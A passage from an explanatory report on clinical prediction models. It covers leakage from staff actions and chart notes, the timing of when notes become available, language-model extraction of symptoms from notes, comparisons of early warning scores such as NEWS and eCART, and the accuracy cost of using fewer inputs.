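| Warning the treating clinician before anyone suspects illness | A fault, because the signal appears only after suspicion |
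| Deciding which of several suspected patients is ill | Little help, because staff have ordered tests for all of them |
| Running in a hospital with different ordering habits | A fault unless a local test shows otherwise |
| Alerting a team that isn't at the bedside | A resource |
| Planning beds and staffing | A resource |
| Finding cases where staff actions and test results disagree | A resource |

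A nurse may be checking a patient every half hour while the intensive-care team has never heard of that patient. A score that rises with the frequency of those checks could bring the team sooner, even though the nurse would learn nothing new from it. The CONCERN early-warning system uses nursing records in this way.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using models built on staff actions to estimate how ill a hospital's patients are overall, so that managers can plan staffing. The models can be useful for this even though doctors already know which of their own patients are sick, because managers don't have that information.

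They also propose comparing a model that uses what staff did with one that uses direct measurements. Suppose a patient has a scan for a blood clot in the lung. The doctor's later actions suggest low risk, but a model that analyzes the scan predicts high risk. Either the doctor has missed something or the scan model is wrong, and both possibilities are worth investigating. The comparison works only if the developer keeps the two kinds of information separate, and a single model trained on the whole record mixes them.

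Even in these uses, a model that depends on clinicians' concern will miss patients nobody is worried about. On an understaffed ward, nurses may take fewer vital signs because they lack time, and the missing checks could make the model underestimate the patients' risk. A hospital that uses such a score to decide where to send help would need to make sure that it isn't sending less to understaffed wards.

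## Can chart text be used at the moment of decision?

Vital signs and laboratory results leave out much of what clinicians know about a patient. Notes also describe symptoms, such as pain that has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, the patient's history, and the clinician's impression. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* points out that models that predict deterioration on hospital wards often accept only data from fixed fields, so they use none of the information in notes.

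Notes can also contain things a form misses. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier much like the Wisconsin opioid screener on 56,227 hospital stays in Chicago, where staff had also asked every patient about drug use. The classifier flagged 1,081 stays in which the patient's answers had not indicated opioid misuse. A reviewer read those charts and judged misuse at least probable in 533. This is not independent proof, because the reviewer relied partly on the same notes as the classifier, but patients may well tell their doctor things they wouldn't tell the staff who screen them.

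### What text added in two older studies

*Creating an automated trigger for sepsis clinical decision support* (Horng, Sontag and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a model can detect infection when a patient first meets the triage nurse in an emergency department. The data covered 230,936 visits to a Boston hospital, 14% of which ended with a diagnosis of infection. The first model used ten features, including age, temperature and the nurse's rating of urgency. Later models added the chief complaint, a few words on why the patient came, and then the nurse's short triage note.

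| Inputs at triage | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and basic patient facts | 0.67 | 56% | 22% |
| The same plus chief complaint | 0.83 | 75% | 32% |
| The same plus triage note | 0.86 | 78% | 38% |

Most of the gain came from the chief complaint. All of the text came from triage, when the model was meant to run, and it was missing less often than the vital signs. Every visit had a chief complaint and 97% had a triage note, while about 7% had no usable temperature.

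The test was fairly easy because Horng and colleagues split the visits at random, so the model was trained on notes from the same department and years as the test notes. They also identified infections from diagnosis codes, which can be incomplete. Some complaints come close to naming an infection, so the nurse may have learned little from the model's prediction. That limitation matters less because the aim was to start a sepsis protocol automatically, without asking nurses to fill in another form.

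In *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (2018), Marafino, Park and colleagues predicted death in hospital for 101,196 intensive-care patients at three hospitals. Older severity scores use only the worst value of each measurement, partly because nurses once had to collect the values by hand. The team started with the highest and lowest values from the first 24 hours, then added trends and other summaries of all the values, and finally the 1,000 most common terms in each hospital's notes.

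| Inputs from the first 24 hours | Number of features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest values | 48 | 0.831 |
| Summaries of all values | 192 | 0.899 |
| The same plus words from notes | 1,192 | 0.922 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came before the team added any text. The text might have contributed more if it had been added first, since a falling blood pressure and the word "shock" carry some of the same information.

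These features suit a prediction made 24 hours after the patient enters intensive care. By then most of the text would be available, except notes that staff had started but not filed. A model running at hour 6 would have far less text. Leakage was also a risk, because 15% of the deaths occurred within the first 24 hours, and those patients' notes could include "expired" or an abbreviation for comfort care only. Marafino and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the patients still alive at 24 hours and found similar gains.

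### How long a note takes to appear

Doctors usually see the patient first and write the note later. In *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, doctors recorded when they saw each patient on their rounds. When doctors wrote notes in the usual way, colleagues could view them a median of 190 minutes after the visit, and the longest wait was about 19 hours. The trial gave other doctors a dictation system, which made no significant difference to the wait.

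Notes can take even longer in emergency departments. Willoughby, Hekman and Schnapp (2025), in *The Effect of Dictation on Emergency Medicine Resident Time to Note Completion*, analyzed about 75,000 notes by trainee doctors. The trainees signed 71% of typed notes and 78% of dictated ones within 24 hours of taking on the patient. For the rest, the final note came too late to inform almost any decision in the emergency department.

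However, a note may be signed well after it is written. Most of these trainees started the note during their shift, so a program with access to drafts could have used it earlier. *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* also reports that final signatures on radiology reports often came late outside working hours because few senior radiologists were available, although a preliminary reading could already exist. A developer therefore has to find out whether the hospital's live system releases drafts or only signed documents.

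The Chicago study shows how much accuracy can be lost by predicting early. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues first ran their classifier on all the notes from each stay, then on only those from the first 24 hours, about a quarter of the total. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.99 to 0.98, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and positive predictive value from 72% to 61%. Only about 1% of patients had reported opioid misuse, which makes the AUROC a poor measure of how often alerts would be false.

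Older notes can still be useful. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) tested this with a model that recommends treatments in intensive care, using nursing notes from MIMIC. A nursing note was available at 94% of the decision points. This fell to 82% when the researchers withheld notes from the previous two hours, and to 69% when they withheld four hours. The estimated quality of the model's recommendations fell by only 1.0% and 2.7%, respectively, compared with 15.5% when they removed the notes altogether. Intensive-care nurses write often, though, so a four-hour gap on an ordinary ward could leave many patients with no recent text.

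### Copied text, local wording and hidden names

A recent note can contain old information. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Suppose a doctor writes on Monday that a patient needs oxygen, and a colleague copies the sentence into Wednesday's note after the patient has stopped needing it. The storage time on Wednesday's note is correct, but a model that uses it to date the sentence will treat the patient as still needing oxygen.

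Much of the remaining text comes from templates. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that in the average 2018 note, 56% of the text came from templates, 15% was copied, and clinicians typed only 29%. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends measuring how similar each note is to the previous one, and having the model give less weight to heavily duplicated notes or make no prediction from them.

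Notes also leave things out. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with recordings of 49 visits. Only 31 of the notes accurately reflected the problems that patients had raised themselves. A program can't extract a symptom from a note if the clinician never wrote it down.

Wording also varies between hospitals, but this may not be a major obstacle. Marafino and colleagues trained a model at each of three hospitals and tested it at the other two. Adding words from notes improved the AUROC in all six pairings, to between 0.85 and 0.92. Common medical terms such as "sepsis" and "extubated" evidently mean much the same at all three hospitals.

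To protect privacy, research collections such as MIMIC also replace names and other identifying details that remain in live notes. In the study by Marafino and colleagues, only the Boston notes had been altered this way, yet models transferred well between Boston and San Francisco. This result is reassuring for models that count common words, but it is weaker evidence about newer models that process whole sentences, including the names and dates.

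Getting permission is the more certain obstacle. At the University of Wisconsin, the opioid screener could alert a clinician within minutes of someone entering a note. But Afshar and colleagues report that the longest delay in building it came from cybersecurity approvals, especially because identifiable patient information had to pass between Epic's and Microsoft's cloud services. A team that develops its model on de-identified notes can postpone this step until it tries to deploy the model.

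### When the note already contains the answer

Some notes are available in time because the clinician has already made the decision the model is supposed to predict. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), Cho, Sutari and colleagues built a model that estimates whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. They found that it relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc". Doctors often write phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of the operation.

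The team hid these words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its predictions became more conservative, and it found fewer of the patients who went home the next day. Cho and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for a model that depends less on the doctor's plan, although they acknowledge that some of the hidden words described legitimate planning. By Yang and colleagues' standard, a plan written before the prediction isn't leakage, and it could help a manager find beds for tomorrow's patients.

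A more basic problem is how the researchers chose the notes. For patients who went home after one day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, their stated rule removed only notes from the day before discharge onward. A patient who left on day 5 could therefore have notes from day 3, which show that the patient was still in hospital. A hospital could not apply this rule during a patient's stay, because it depends on the discharge date.

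The team's companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, reports better calibration after hiding the words, but three of its four models then identified no next-day discharges. Judging by its figures, only about 4% of patients in that test went home the next day, compared with about a fifth in the original test. A model that gives everyone a low probability will look well calibrated when so few patients go home the next day, so the improvement may have little to do with hiding the words.

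### Turning sentences into features

Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, have made notes much easier to use. Earlier systems needed hand-written rules or thousands of labelled examples for each item they extracted, but a language model often needs only a short written instruction. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues, 2025) used this method to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients, about as accurately as doctors reviewing the records.

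*Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (Schipper, Belgers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extracted features are good enough for a prediction model. The prediction model estimates the probability of appendicitis from vital signs, basic patient facts and 16 signs and symptoms, such as nausea and the location of pain. A small language model, Qwen 2.5, extracted the 16 items from Dutch emergency reports. It can run on a laptop with a suitable graphics card, so the notes can stay in the hospital.

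| Who extracted the signs and symptoms | Accuracy of extraction | AUROC for appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, brief instructions | 91.0% | 0.871 |
| Language model, detailed instructions | 92.9% | 0.911 |
| First emergency doctor | 96.1% | 0.917 |
| Second emergency doctor | 95.1% | 0.924 |

The detailed instructions explained local shorthand, such as "N+" for nausea. In the reports the team used to develop them, explanations like this raised the accuracy for nausea from 80% to 95%. Hospitals that write notes differently may therefore need different instructions, but rewriting a paragraph is much easier than labelling thousands of notes and retraining a model.

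The AUROCs come from only 68 patients, so the small differences between the language model and the doctors could be due to chance. The researchers also left out patients whose reports had too little information about the history or examination. Several of the 16 items come from the physical examination, so the appendicitis model can't run until a doctor has examined the patient and written up the findings.

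### A live test in sepsis

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a system at the University of California San Diego that uses features extracted from chart text in live predictions. Every hour, an existing model called COMPOSER calculates a sepsis score between 0 and 1 from vital signs, laboratory results and other routine data. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert, and a score below 0.5 does not.

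For scores in between, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that can look like it. A separate formula then ranks the conditions by probability. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found that a bacterial infection is suspected.

The team ran the system silently in two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024, covering 754 visits.

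| Silent live test | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from one every hour and a half to one every six hours. The running cost appears modest, because the system called the language model about ten times a day and the hospital could switch off the expensive server between calls.

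The true improvement is probably smaller, because the scoring rule favoured the new system. An alert counted as correct if a patient with sepsis had severe sepsis among the top five conditions, but it counted as false only if a patient without sepsis had severe sepsis ranked first. In practice, severe sepsis needs only to be in the top five to trigger an alert, so staff would see some false alarms that the study did not count. The sensitivity figures are also higher than they would be for the whole department, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once.

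The notes limit how early the system can help. It made predictions only for patients who already had a doctor's note or an imaging report, though it could use an incomplete note. Sepsis began at a median of two to three hours after triage, which leaves little time to write a note. And if the language model picks up a suspected infection because a doctor has written it down, the alert can't be the first warning. Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign the alerts would still be useful, but it may also mean staff were already aware of the problem.

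### Skipping the features

A language model can also make the prediction itself. When Shashikumar and colleagues asked theirs directly whether a patient had sepsis, sensitivity was 34% and positive predictive value was 35%, both much lower than with extracted signs. They used Mixtral 8x7B, now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

Training a model for one prediction works better. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small language model called NYUTron on 7.25 million notes from a New York hospital group. One version predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It runs when the doctor signs the discharge note, so the text it needs always exists.

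This version had an AUROC of 0.84 on notes from the same period as its training data and 0.80 on later notes, which are closer to those it would process in live use. A standard model with four inputs, such as length of stay, scored about 0.05 lower. A model that used all the available laboratory results and vital signs would have been harder to beat. Further training on each hospital's own notes improved NYUTron's performance there, so local wording still made some difference.

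*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) arranges MIMIC notes by timestamp, generates questions from the notes available at a chosen moment, and uses later notes to find the answers. This removes the need to choose features, but the test is realistic only if the timestamps show when the notes were actually stored.

### An assistant inside the record

Hospitals are also giving clinicians language models for general use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the Epic record at a university hospital in Brussels. A doctor opens it from a patient's chart and types a question, and the assistant answers using the patient's documents.

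In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 doctors used it daily and five stopped after trying it. The hospital then offered it to all doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and just over half used it at least once a week.

Users in the pilot mostly wanted help finding and writing information, not a risk score. Of their conversations, 30% began with a request for a summary, 29% with a search for a particular fact and 15% with a request to draft a note. Another 25% asked about possible diagnoses, which was the closest any came to prediction. Griot and colleagues did not measure whether the assistant saved time or improved care.

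Its error rate is also uncertain, because doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers in the pilot. They marked 22 of these as poor, most often because something was missing. In one case, the hospital's data connection had not properly indexed a set of pathology results, so the language model never received them.

The only reported hallucination, meaning a statement with no basis in the record, was that a patient was being considered for palliative care. The doctor replied that this was true but that nobody had documented it yet. The assistant can use only signed documents, so the staff will often know things it can't find.

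The hospital paid $400,000 for the server, which it also uses for other projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model could handle many of the same tasks on equipment costing less than $50,000.

### The note that nobody has written yet

Language models have largely solved the problem of turning chart text into usable features, and they handle abbreviations and local wording better than older programs. But they can't use a note until it has been written. If a doctor examines a patient at 9:40 am and writes the note at 12:50 pm, a better language model helps very little with decisions made in the three hours between.

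Software that listens to the visit and drafts the note could shorten the wait for notes, but the early evidence is mixed. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* found that doctors completed 9% of notes on the same day when they used such a tool and 34% when they didn't. After the researchers accounted for differences between doctors and appointments, the tool had no clear effect. A draft may exist long before the doctor completes the note, but a model that uses it will also take in any errors the doctor would have corrected.

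Developers can instead use text that staff write at the moment of care, such as the triage notes in Horng and colleagues' study. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) used pager messages to predict cardiac arrests, emergency calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care. A message is available as soon as someone sends it and needs no signature. But like a test order, it often reflects a concern that staff already have.

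## How much accuracy is lost when a model uses only routinely collected data?

Developers who expect an input to be late or missing can leave it out, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. To measure the loss, researchers train one model on a fuller set of inputs and another on a restricted set, then test both on the same patients. Most of these comparisons use structured data, meaning values in fixed fields, such as vital signs, laboratory results and diagnosis codes.

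### Fuller and restricted inputs on the same patients

In *Machine learning-based clinical decision support for infection risk prediction*, Feng, Noren and colleagues (2023) predicted hospital-acquired infections using data up to one hour before staff first suspected infection. In *Development and validation of prognostic machine learning models*, Jawad, Shaker and colleagues (2024) used blood tests, age and sex to predict death after an emergency admission in Copenhagen. *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes CURIAL, a family of models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19.

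In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) predicted suicide attempts after mental health visits in seven US health systems. In *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, Khezrimotlagh (2026) predicted return visits to emergency departments in New York State. In the oldest comparison, from 2008, Thomas Gaziano and others tested a heart-disease formula with and without a cholesterol measurement. According to Health Imaging's *Lancet* report, they used data on 6,186 people, who had 1,529 first heart attacks, strokes or similar events over 21 years.

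| Outcome | Fuller inputs | Restricted inputs | AUROC, fuller | AUROC, restricted | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection caught in hospital | 163 measurements | The 36 most common | 0.884 | 0.862 | 293,109 patients |
| Infection caught in hospital | 163 measurements | No laboratory tests | 0.884 | 0.810 | 293,109 patients |
| Death within 3 days | 15 blood tests and basic facts | 5 of them | 0.93 | 0.89 | 48,841 admissions |
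| Death within a year | 15 blood tests and basic facts | 5 of them | 0.89 | 0.86 | 48,841 admissions |
| COVID-19 | Vital signs and four groups of blood tests | Vital signs and blood count | 0.878 | 0.843 | 22,857 patients |
| First cardiovascular event, women | Risk factors with cholesterol | Body-mass index instead of cholesterol | 0.829 | 0.831 | 6,186 men and women |
| Suicide attempt within 90 days | About 1,500 detailed items | About 100 simpler items | 0.858 | 0.848 | 15.2 million visits |
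| Return visit within 30 days | All codes | First 5 diagnosis and 5 procedure codes | 0.570 | 0.560 | 50,000 visits |

The largest loss in accuracy is 0.074, and the heart-disease formula lost none. An average of these figures would mean little because the outcomes differ and so do the restrictions. Dropping the rarest of 163 measurements is a much smaller change than dropping every laboratory test.

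The heart-disease result is useful for clinics without a laboratory. Pandya, Weinstein and Gaziano (2011) later compared the formula without cholesterol to four scores that need laboratory tests. The formula uses age, sex, smoking, diabetes, systolic blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, and body-mass index. A nurse can collect all of these in one visit with a few questions, a scale, a height measure and a blood pressure cuff.

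*Comparison of WHO laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based CVD risk charts among hypertensive adults*, a newer study from West Africa, reports a correlation of 0.948 between the World Health Organization's two heart-risk charts in 319 adults. The correlation was weaker, at 0.716, in people aged 50 or under. The study measured only how well the charts agree, so it doesn't test the same conclusion, even though it seems to support it. Nobody followed the patients to see which chart was right, and two charts that share most of their inputs will tend to agree even if both are wrong.

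The return-visit study shows how "comparable" accuracy can mislead. Khezrimotlagh's restricted model scored within 0.01 of the fuller one, but both were close to the 0.5 a coin toss would score. One of the restricted models flagged about 71% of the patients who came back. Of the patients it flagged, 22.7% returned, compared with 21.1% of all patients, so the flag was almost no help in predicting who would return.

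The restriction also removed little or nothing for many patients, because about 74% of visits had five or fewer diagnosis codes and 53% had five or fewer procedure codes. The codes had no timestamps, so the first five may not have been recorded any earlier than the rest. We therefore can't tell from this study how much accuracy a useful readmission model would lose.

### What a small fall in AUROC can cost

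Even a drop of 0.02 or 0.03 means more missed patients or extra alerts for a hospital. Feng and colleagues also reported each model's sensitivity at 90% specificity. The full model caught 63.5% of infections, the model with 36 measurements caught 57.4%, and the model without laboratory tests caught 44.9%. Out of 1,000 infected patients, the hospital would miss 61 more than with the full model if it dropped the rarer measurements, and 186 more if it dropped all the laboratory tests.

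The choice of method mattered even more. These three models combined many small decision trees. A standard regression with all 163 measurements had an AUROC of only 0.772, lower than that of the tree-based model without laboratory results.

All these figures are probably too high for an ordinary ward. Feng and colleagues compared infected patients with patients who had no infection code and, in most of the hospitals, no test for bacteria. They left out patients whom doctors had suspected of having an infection but who did not have one. These patients are the hardest to tell apart from infected patients, and the researchers expect their model to give more false alarms for them.

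Removing inputs from the COVID-19 models reduced accuracy a lot in one case and hardly at all in another. The original CURIAL model used vital signs, a blood gas test (which measures oxygen and acidity) and several groups of routine blood tests. Soltan and colleagues first removed the blood gas and clotting tests, which hospitals don't perform on everyone. Sensitivity fell from 73.6% to 72.9% and specificity rose from 86.6% to 87.3%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

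The smallest model kept only vital signs and the complete blood count. Its sensitivity was 74.7%, slightly higher than the middle model's, but its specificity fell to 78.6%. Of the 22,857 patients, 20,845 did not have COVID-19, so the smallest model would have raised about 1,800 more false alarms than the middle one.

The smallest model was faster, however. Soltan and colleagues put a blood analyser in an Oxford emergency department and got predictions a median of 45 minutes after patients arrived, while the hospital laboratory took 76 minutes to return the blood count alone. Doctors did not see the predictions during this test, so no patient waited because of a false alarm. Under the procedure that Soltan and colleagues propose, a patient with a false alarm would stay in an area with extra precautions until a laboratory test for the virus came back, which in Oxford took a median of more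 than seven hours from arrival. Whether saving half an hour justifies 1,800 such waits depends on how many of those areas the hospital has.

Pairing the model with a rapid swab test recovered some of the lost accuracy. In 3,207 admissions, Soltan and colleagues treated a patient as a suspected case if either the model or the swab test was positive. The AUROC was 0.919 with the smallest model and 0.925 with the middle one, a much narrower gap than before. But this rule can only add suspected cases, so it cannot remove the smallest model's extra false alarms.

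Shortreed and colleagues compared two models for predicting suicide attempts. Both used records that health systems already keep, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and questionnaires, but the fuller model added detail about when and how often each item had appeared over the previous five years. Its advantage was small. If a clinic followed up the 1% of visits with the highest scores, the fuller model would identify 18.2% of the visits that came before an attempt, compared with 16.0% for the simpler model, a difference of about 660 of the 29,910 such visits in the test data.

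The simpler model's one clear weakness was that it overestimated risk more than the fuller model did. Among the visits in its highest-risk 1%, it predicted that 14.9% would be followed by an attempt, and 10.4% were. The fuller model predicted 12.3% for its own highest-risk 1%, and the actual figure was 11.1%. A health system can often correct this kind of error without collecting more data, by adjusting the probabilities to match what happened to its own patients.

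### Why extra inputs add less and less

Many clinical measurements contain overlapping information. Jawad and colleagues started with 27 variables, including creatinine, urea and an estimate of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine. Once a model has one of these, the other two add little. Most of their models did not improve when given more than ten to fifteen variables.

The bell-curve calculation used earlier for polygenic scores can show how strong this effect is. Suppose that each test alone separates patients with and without the outcome by *d* standard deviations, and that any two tests have a correlation of *r* within each group. For *n* tests together:

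combined distance² = (n × d²) ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The table shows the effect of adding more tests when they are unrelated to one another (*r* = 0) and when they largely overlap (*r* = 0.8), with *d* set to 1.

| Number of tests (invented example) | AUROC, unrelated tests | AUROC, overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

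Adding more overlapping tests can never raise the AUROC above 0.79. Even with unrelated tests, each one raises it by less than the one before, because the AUROC can't go above 1. Real measurements fall between the two columns, and some are much weaker than others.

Overlap probably explains the small gain in the suicide study. A shortage of cases is an unlikely reason, because Shortreed and colleagues' data included about 98,000 visits followed by an attempt. With all the detailed items, regression reached an AUROC of 0.850, only 0.002 above the simpler model, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.846. The fuller model reached 0.858 only by combining three methods.

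With less data, extra inputs can make a model worse, because the model may learn coincidences in the training patients that don't hold for other patients. The AUROC of Khezrimotlagh's model rose from 0.541 with one code of each type to 0.559 with three, then fell to 0.546 with all of them. The fall could be chance, but it is also consistent with the later codes being mostly noise.

*Comparing Machine Learning Models and Statistical Models for Predicting Heart Failure Events* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 202 studies of statistical models, such as regression formulas and point scores, and 78 studies of machine-learning models. All of the models predicted death or readmission in patients with heart failure. Most of the machine-learning models fell short of the common rule of thumb of at least ten patients with the outcome for every input.

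The machine-learning models used on average eight times as many predictors as the statistical models. The medians were 62 and 11, and a few machine-learning models had more than 1,000. By the rule of thumb of ten deaths per predictor, a model with 62 predictors needs data on 620 deaths, while one with 11 needs 110. Sun and colleagues judged that 69% of the machine-learning models had too few patients, compared with 11% of the statistical ones.

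| Heart-failure models | Statistical | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of predictors | 11 | 62 |
| Pooled AUROC for death | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Pooled AUROC for readmission | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Studies that validated an existing model | 101 of 202 | 0 of 78 |

The pooled figures come from different groups of patients, so they are a rough guide. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases in which researchers had built both kinds of model on the same data. Machine learning did better in 39, and in 22 the difference was statistically significant. This advantage may not hold in other hospitals, because nobody had externally validated any of the machine-learning models.

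Sun and colleagues suggest that the number of predictors and a lack of computing infrastructure may explain this. Their review can't confirm it, because most of the machine-learning models were also fairly new and other researchers had had less time to test them. But incomplete reporting was an obstacle, since only 46% of the machine-learning studies gave a detailed list of predictors. Without that list, another hospital can't check which of the predictors it records.

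*A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026) compared seven methods in young people with depression. Deep learning and random forests lost accuracy when tested on an external group of patients, while a combination of two simpler methods stayed accurate. The researchers link this difference to the number of suicide attempts available for each input.

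### Where the missing inputs matter

Removing an input reduces accuracy more when no other input measures the same thing. Vital signs can't fully replace blood chemistry, so Feng and colleagues lost far more accuracy by dropping all the laboratory tests than by dropping only the rare ones. For the same reason, adding a few words about why the patient came made predictions from vital signs at triage much more accurate, and gene expression identifies viral infections better than routine blood markers do.

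Averages can also understate the value of a rarely used test. Feng and colleagues ranked the inputs to one of their models across all patients, then again among only the patients who had each measurement. Iron-binding capacity, fibrinogen (a clotting protein) and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (a marker of inflammation) ranked in the top five among patients who had them, but outside the top 15 across all patients. Only 2% to 5% of patients had these tests. Removing such tests barely changes the overall AUROC, but it could noticeably worsen predictions for the few patients who had them.

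Even a short list of inputs may not be available everywhere. One of Jawad and colleagues' best predictors of death within a year was suPAR, an inflammation marker that the Copenhagen hospital measured in every standard admission panel. Many hospitals don't measure it routinely, so they would need to replace it with another input or start testing for it. The Copenhagen AUROCs may also be too high. The team split the data by admission, and the 48,841 admissions came from 28,671 patients, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.

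### Early warning scores compared

Hospitals can predict deterioration with simple bedside scores or with models that use much more of the patient's record. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. This happened in 4.6% of stays.

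NEWS, its revision NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are simple sums of points. The other three scores, eCART, the Rothman Index and Epic's Deterioration Index, are commercial products. The alert columns below use a moderate threshold, which the researchers set for each score to match the sensitivity of NEWS at 5 points as closely as possible. The last column uses a higher threshold, meant for more urgent alerts.

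| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught | Median warning, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 20% | 84% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 30% | 82% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 32% | 84% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 21% | 71% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33% | 82% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 36% | 83% | 5 hours |

A nurse can calculate NEWS by hand from only seven bedside observations. It did as well as the Rothman Index by AUROC and better than Epic's index. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product that uses more of the record is more accurate.

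eCART did much better than NEWS, catching almost as many deteriorating patients (13,989 compared with 14,055) while raising alerts in 41,540 fewer stays. Its 97 inputs include vital signs, laboratory values, nursing records and trends (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*).

Two of eCART's most influential inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours. None of the other five scores uses them, but NEWS uses the current values of both, so a hospital that can calculate NEWS can also supply these two inputs if it keeps earlier readings. Some of eCART's advantage therefore comes from making better use of routine data. Edelson and colleagues also credit its method, which combines decision trees and handles missing values well, but they did not measure how much the data and the method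 each contributed.

Part of the gain may also come from staff concern, because the day's highest reading tends to rise when worried nurses take more readings. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether any of the scores found patients whom clinicians had not already noticed.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Also, the Epic and Rothman scores were in use during the study, so staff could have acted on a high score and prevented the deterioration it predicted, which would make a correct alert look false. The researchers calculated the other four scores afterwards from stored data. They found similar results at campuses with and without mobile alerts, which suggests that staff acting on the scores did not distort the comparison much.

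Other researchers have ranked the scores differently. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier evaluations of Epic's index, and in two of them it appeared to do better than NEWS. One of these counted emergency team calls as deterioration, and staff may have made some of those calls because of the Epic score. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published details of the index's structure or training, which also makes it hard to say why the index does well or badly.

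eCART kept its lead in a larger test, although the two studies share several researchers. Churpek and colleagues ran it on 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals and got an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. On live data from another 205,946 admissions, the figures were 0.828 and 0.767. A model with 97 inputs can therefore work at the bedside if nearly all of them come from ordinary care.

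Even so, eCART's accuracy varied with how thoroughly staff kept records. One of the three health systems had more gaps in its breathing-rate trends, probably because staff there recorded breathing rates less often. eCART's AUROC on past admissions was 0.807 there, compared with 0.861 and 0.872 in the other two. NEWS, a simpler score, also had its lowest AUROC there, at 0.744. The missing readings may not be the only cause, since the patients differed too.

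### Counting the patients a model can't score

Testing both models on the same patients shows what a restriction costs but leaves out its main benefit. A model with fewer inputs can usually score more people. Coverage is the share of intended patients for whom a model's inputs are available in time. If a model can't run without all its inputs, the number of cases it catches is:

cases caught = true cases × coverage of true cases × sensitivity

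In this invented example, 100 patients have a serious infection. The richer model needs a special test that 40% of them get in time. The simpler model needs only vital signs and a blood count, which 98% of them have. The 98% is realistic for blood counts in an emergency department, since more than 98.5% of the patients in Soltan and colleagues' study had one.

| Invented example | Richer model | Simpler model |
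|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| True cases with all inputs in time | 40 | 98 |
| Sensitivity when the inputs are available | 85% | 75% |
| Cases caught | 34 | 73.5 |

The richer model is better for every patient it can score, but it catches fewer than half as many cases as the model using routine data. To catch as many, it would need inputs for 86.5% of the true cases (73.5 ÷ 0.85 = 86.5). A published comparison restricted to patients with the special test would show only the 85% and 75% figures, so the richer model would look like the obvious choice.

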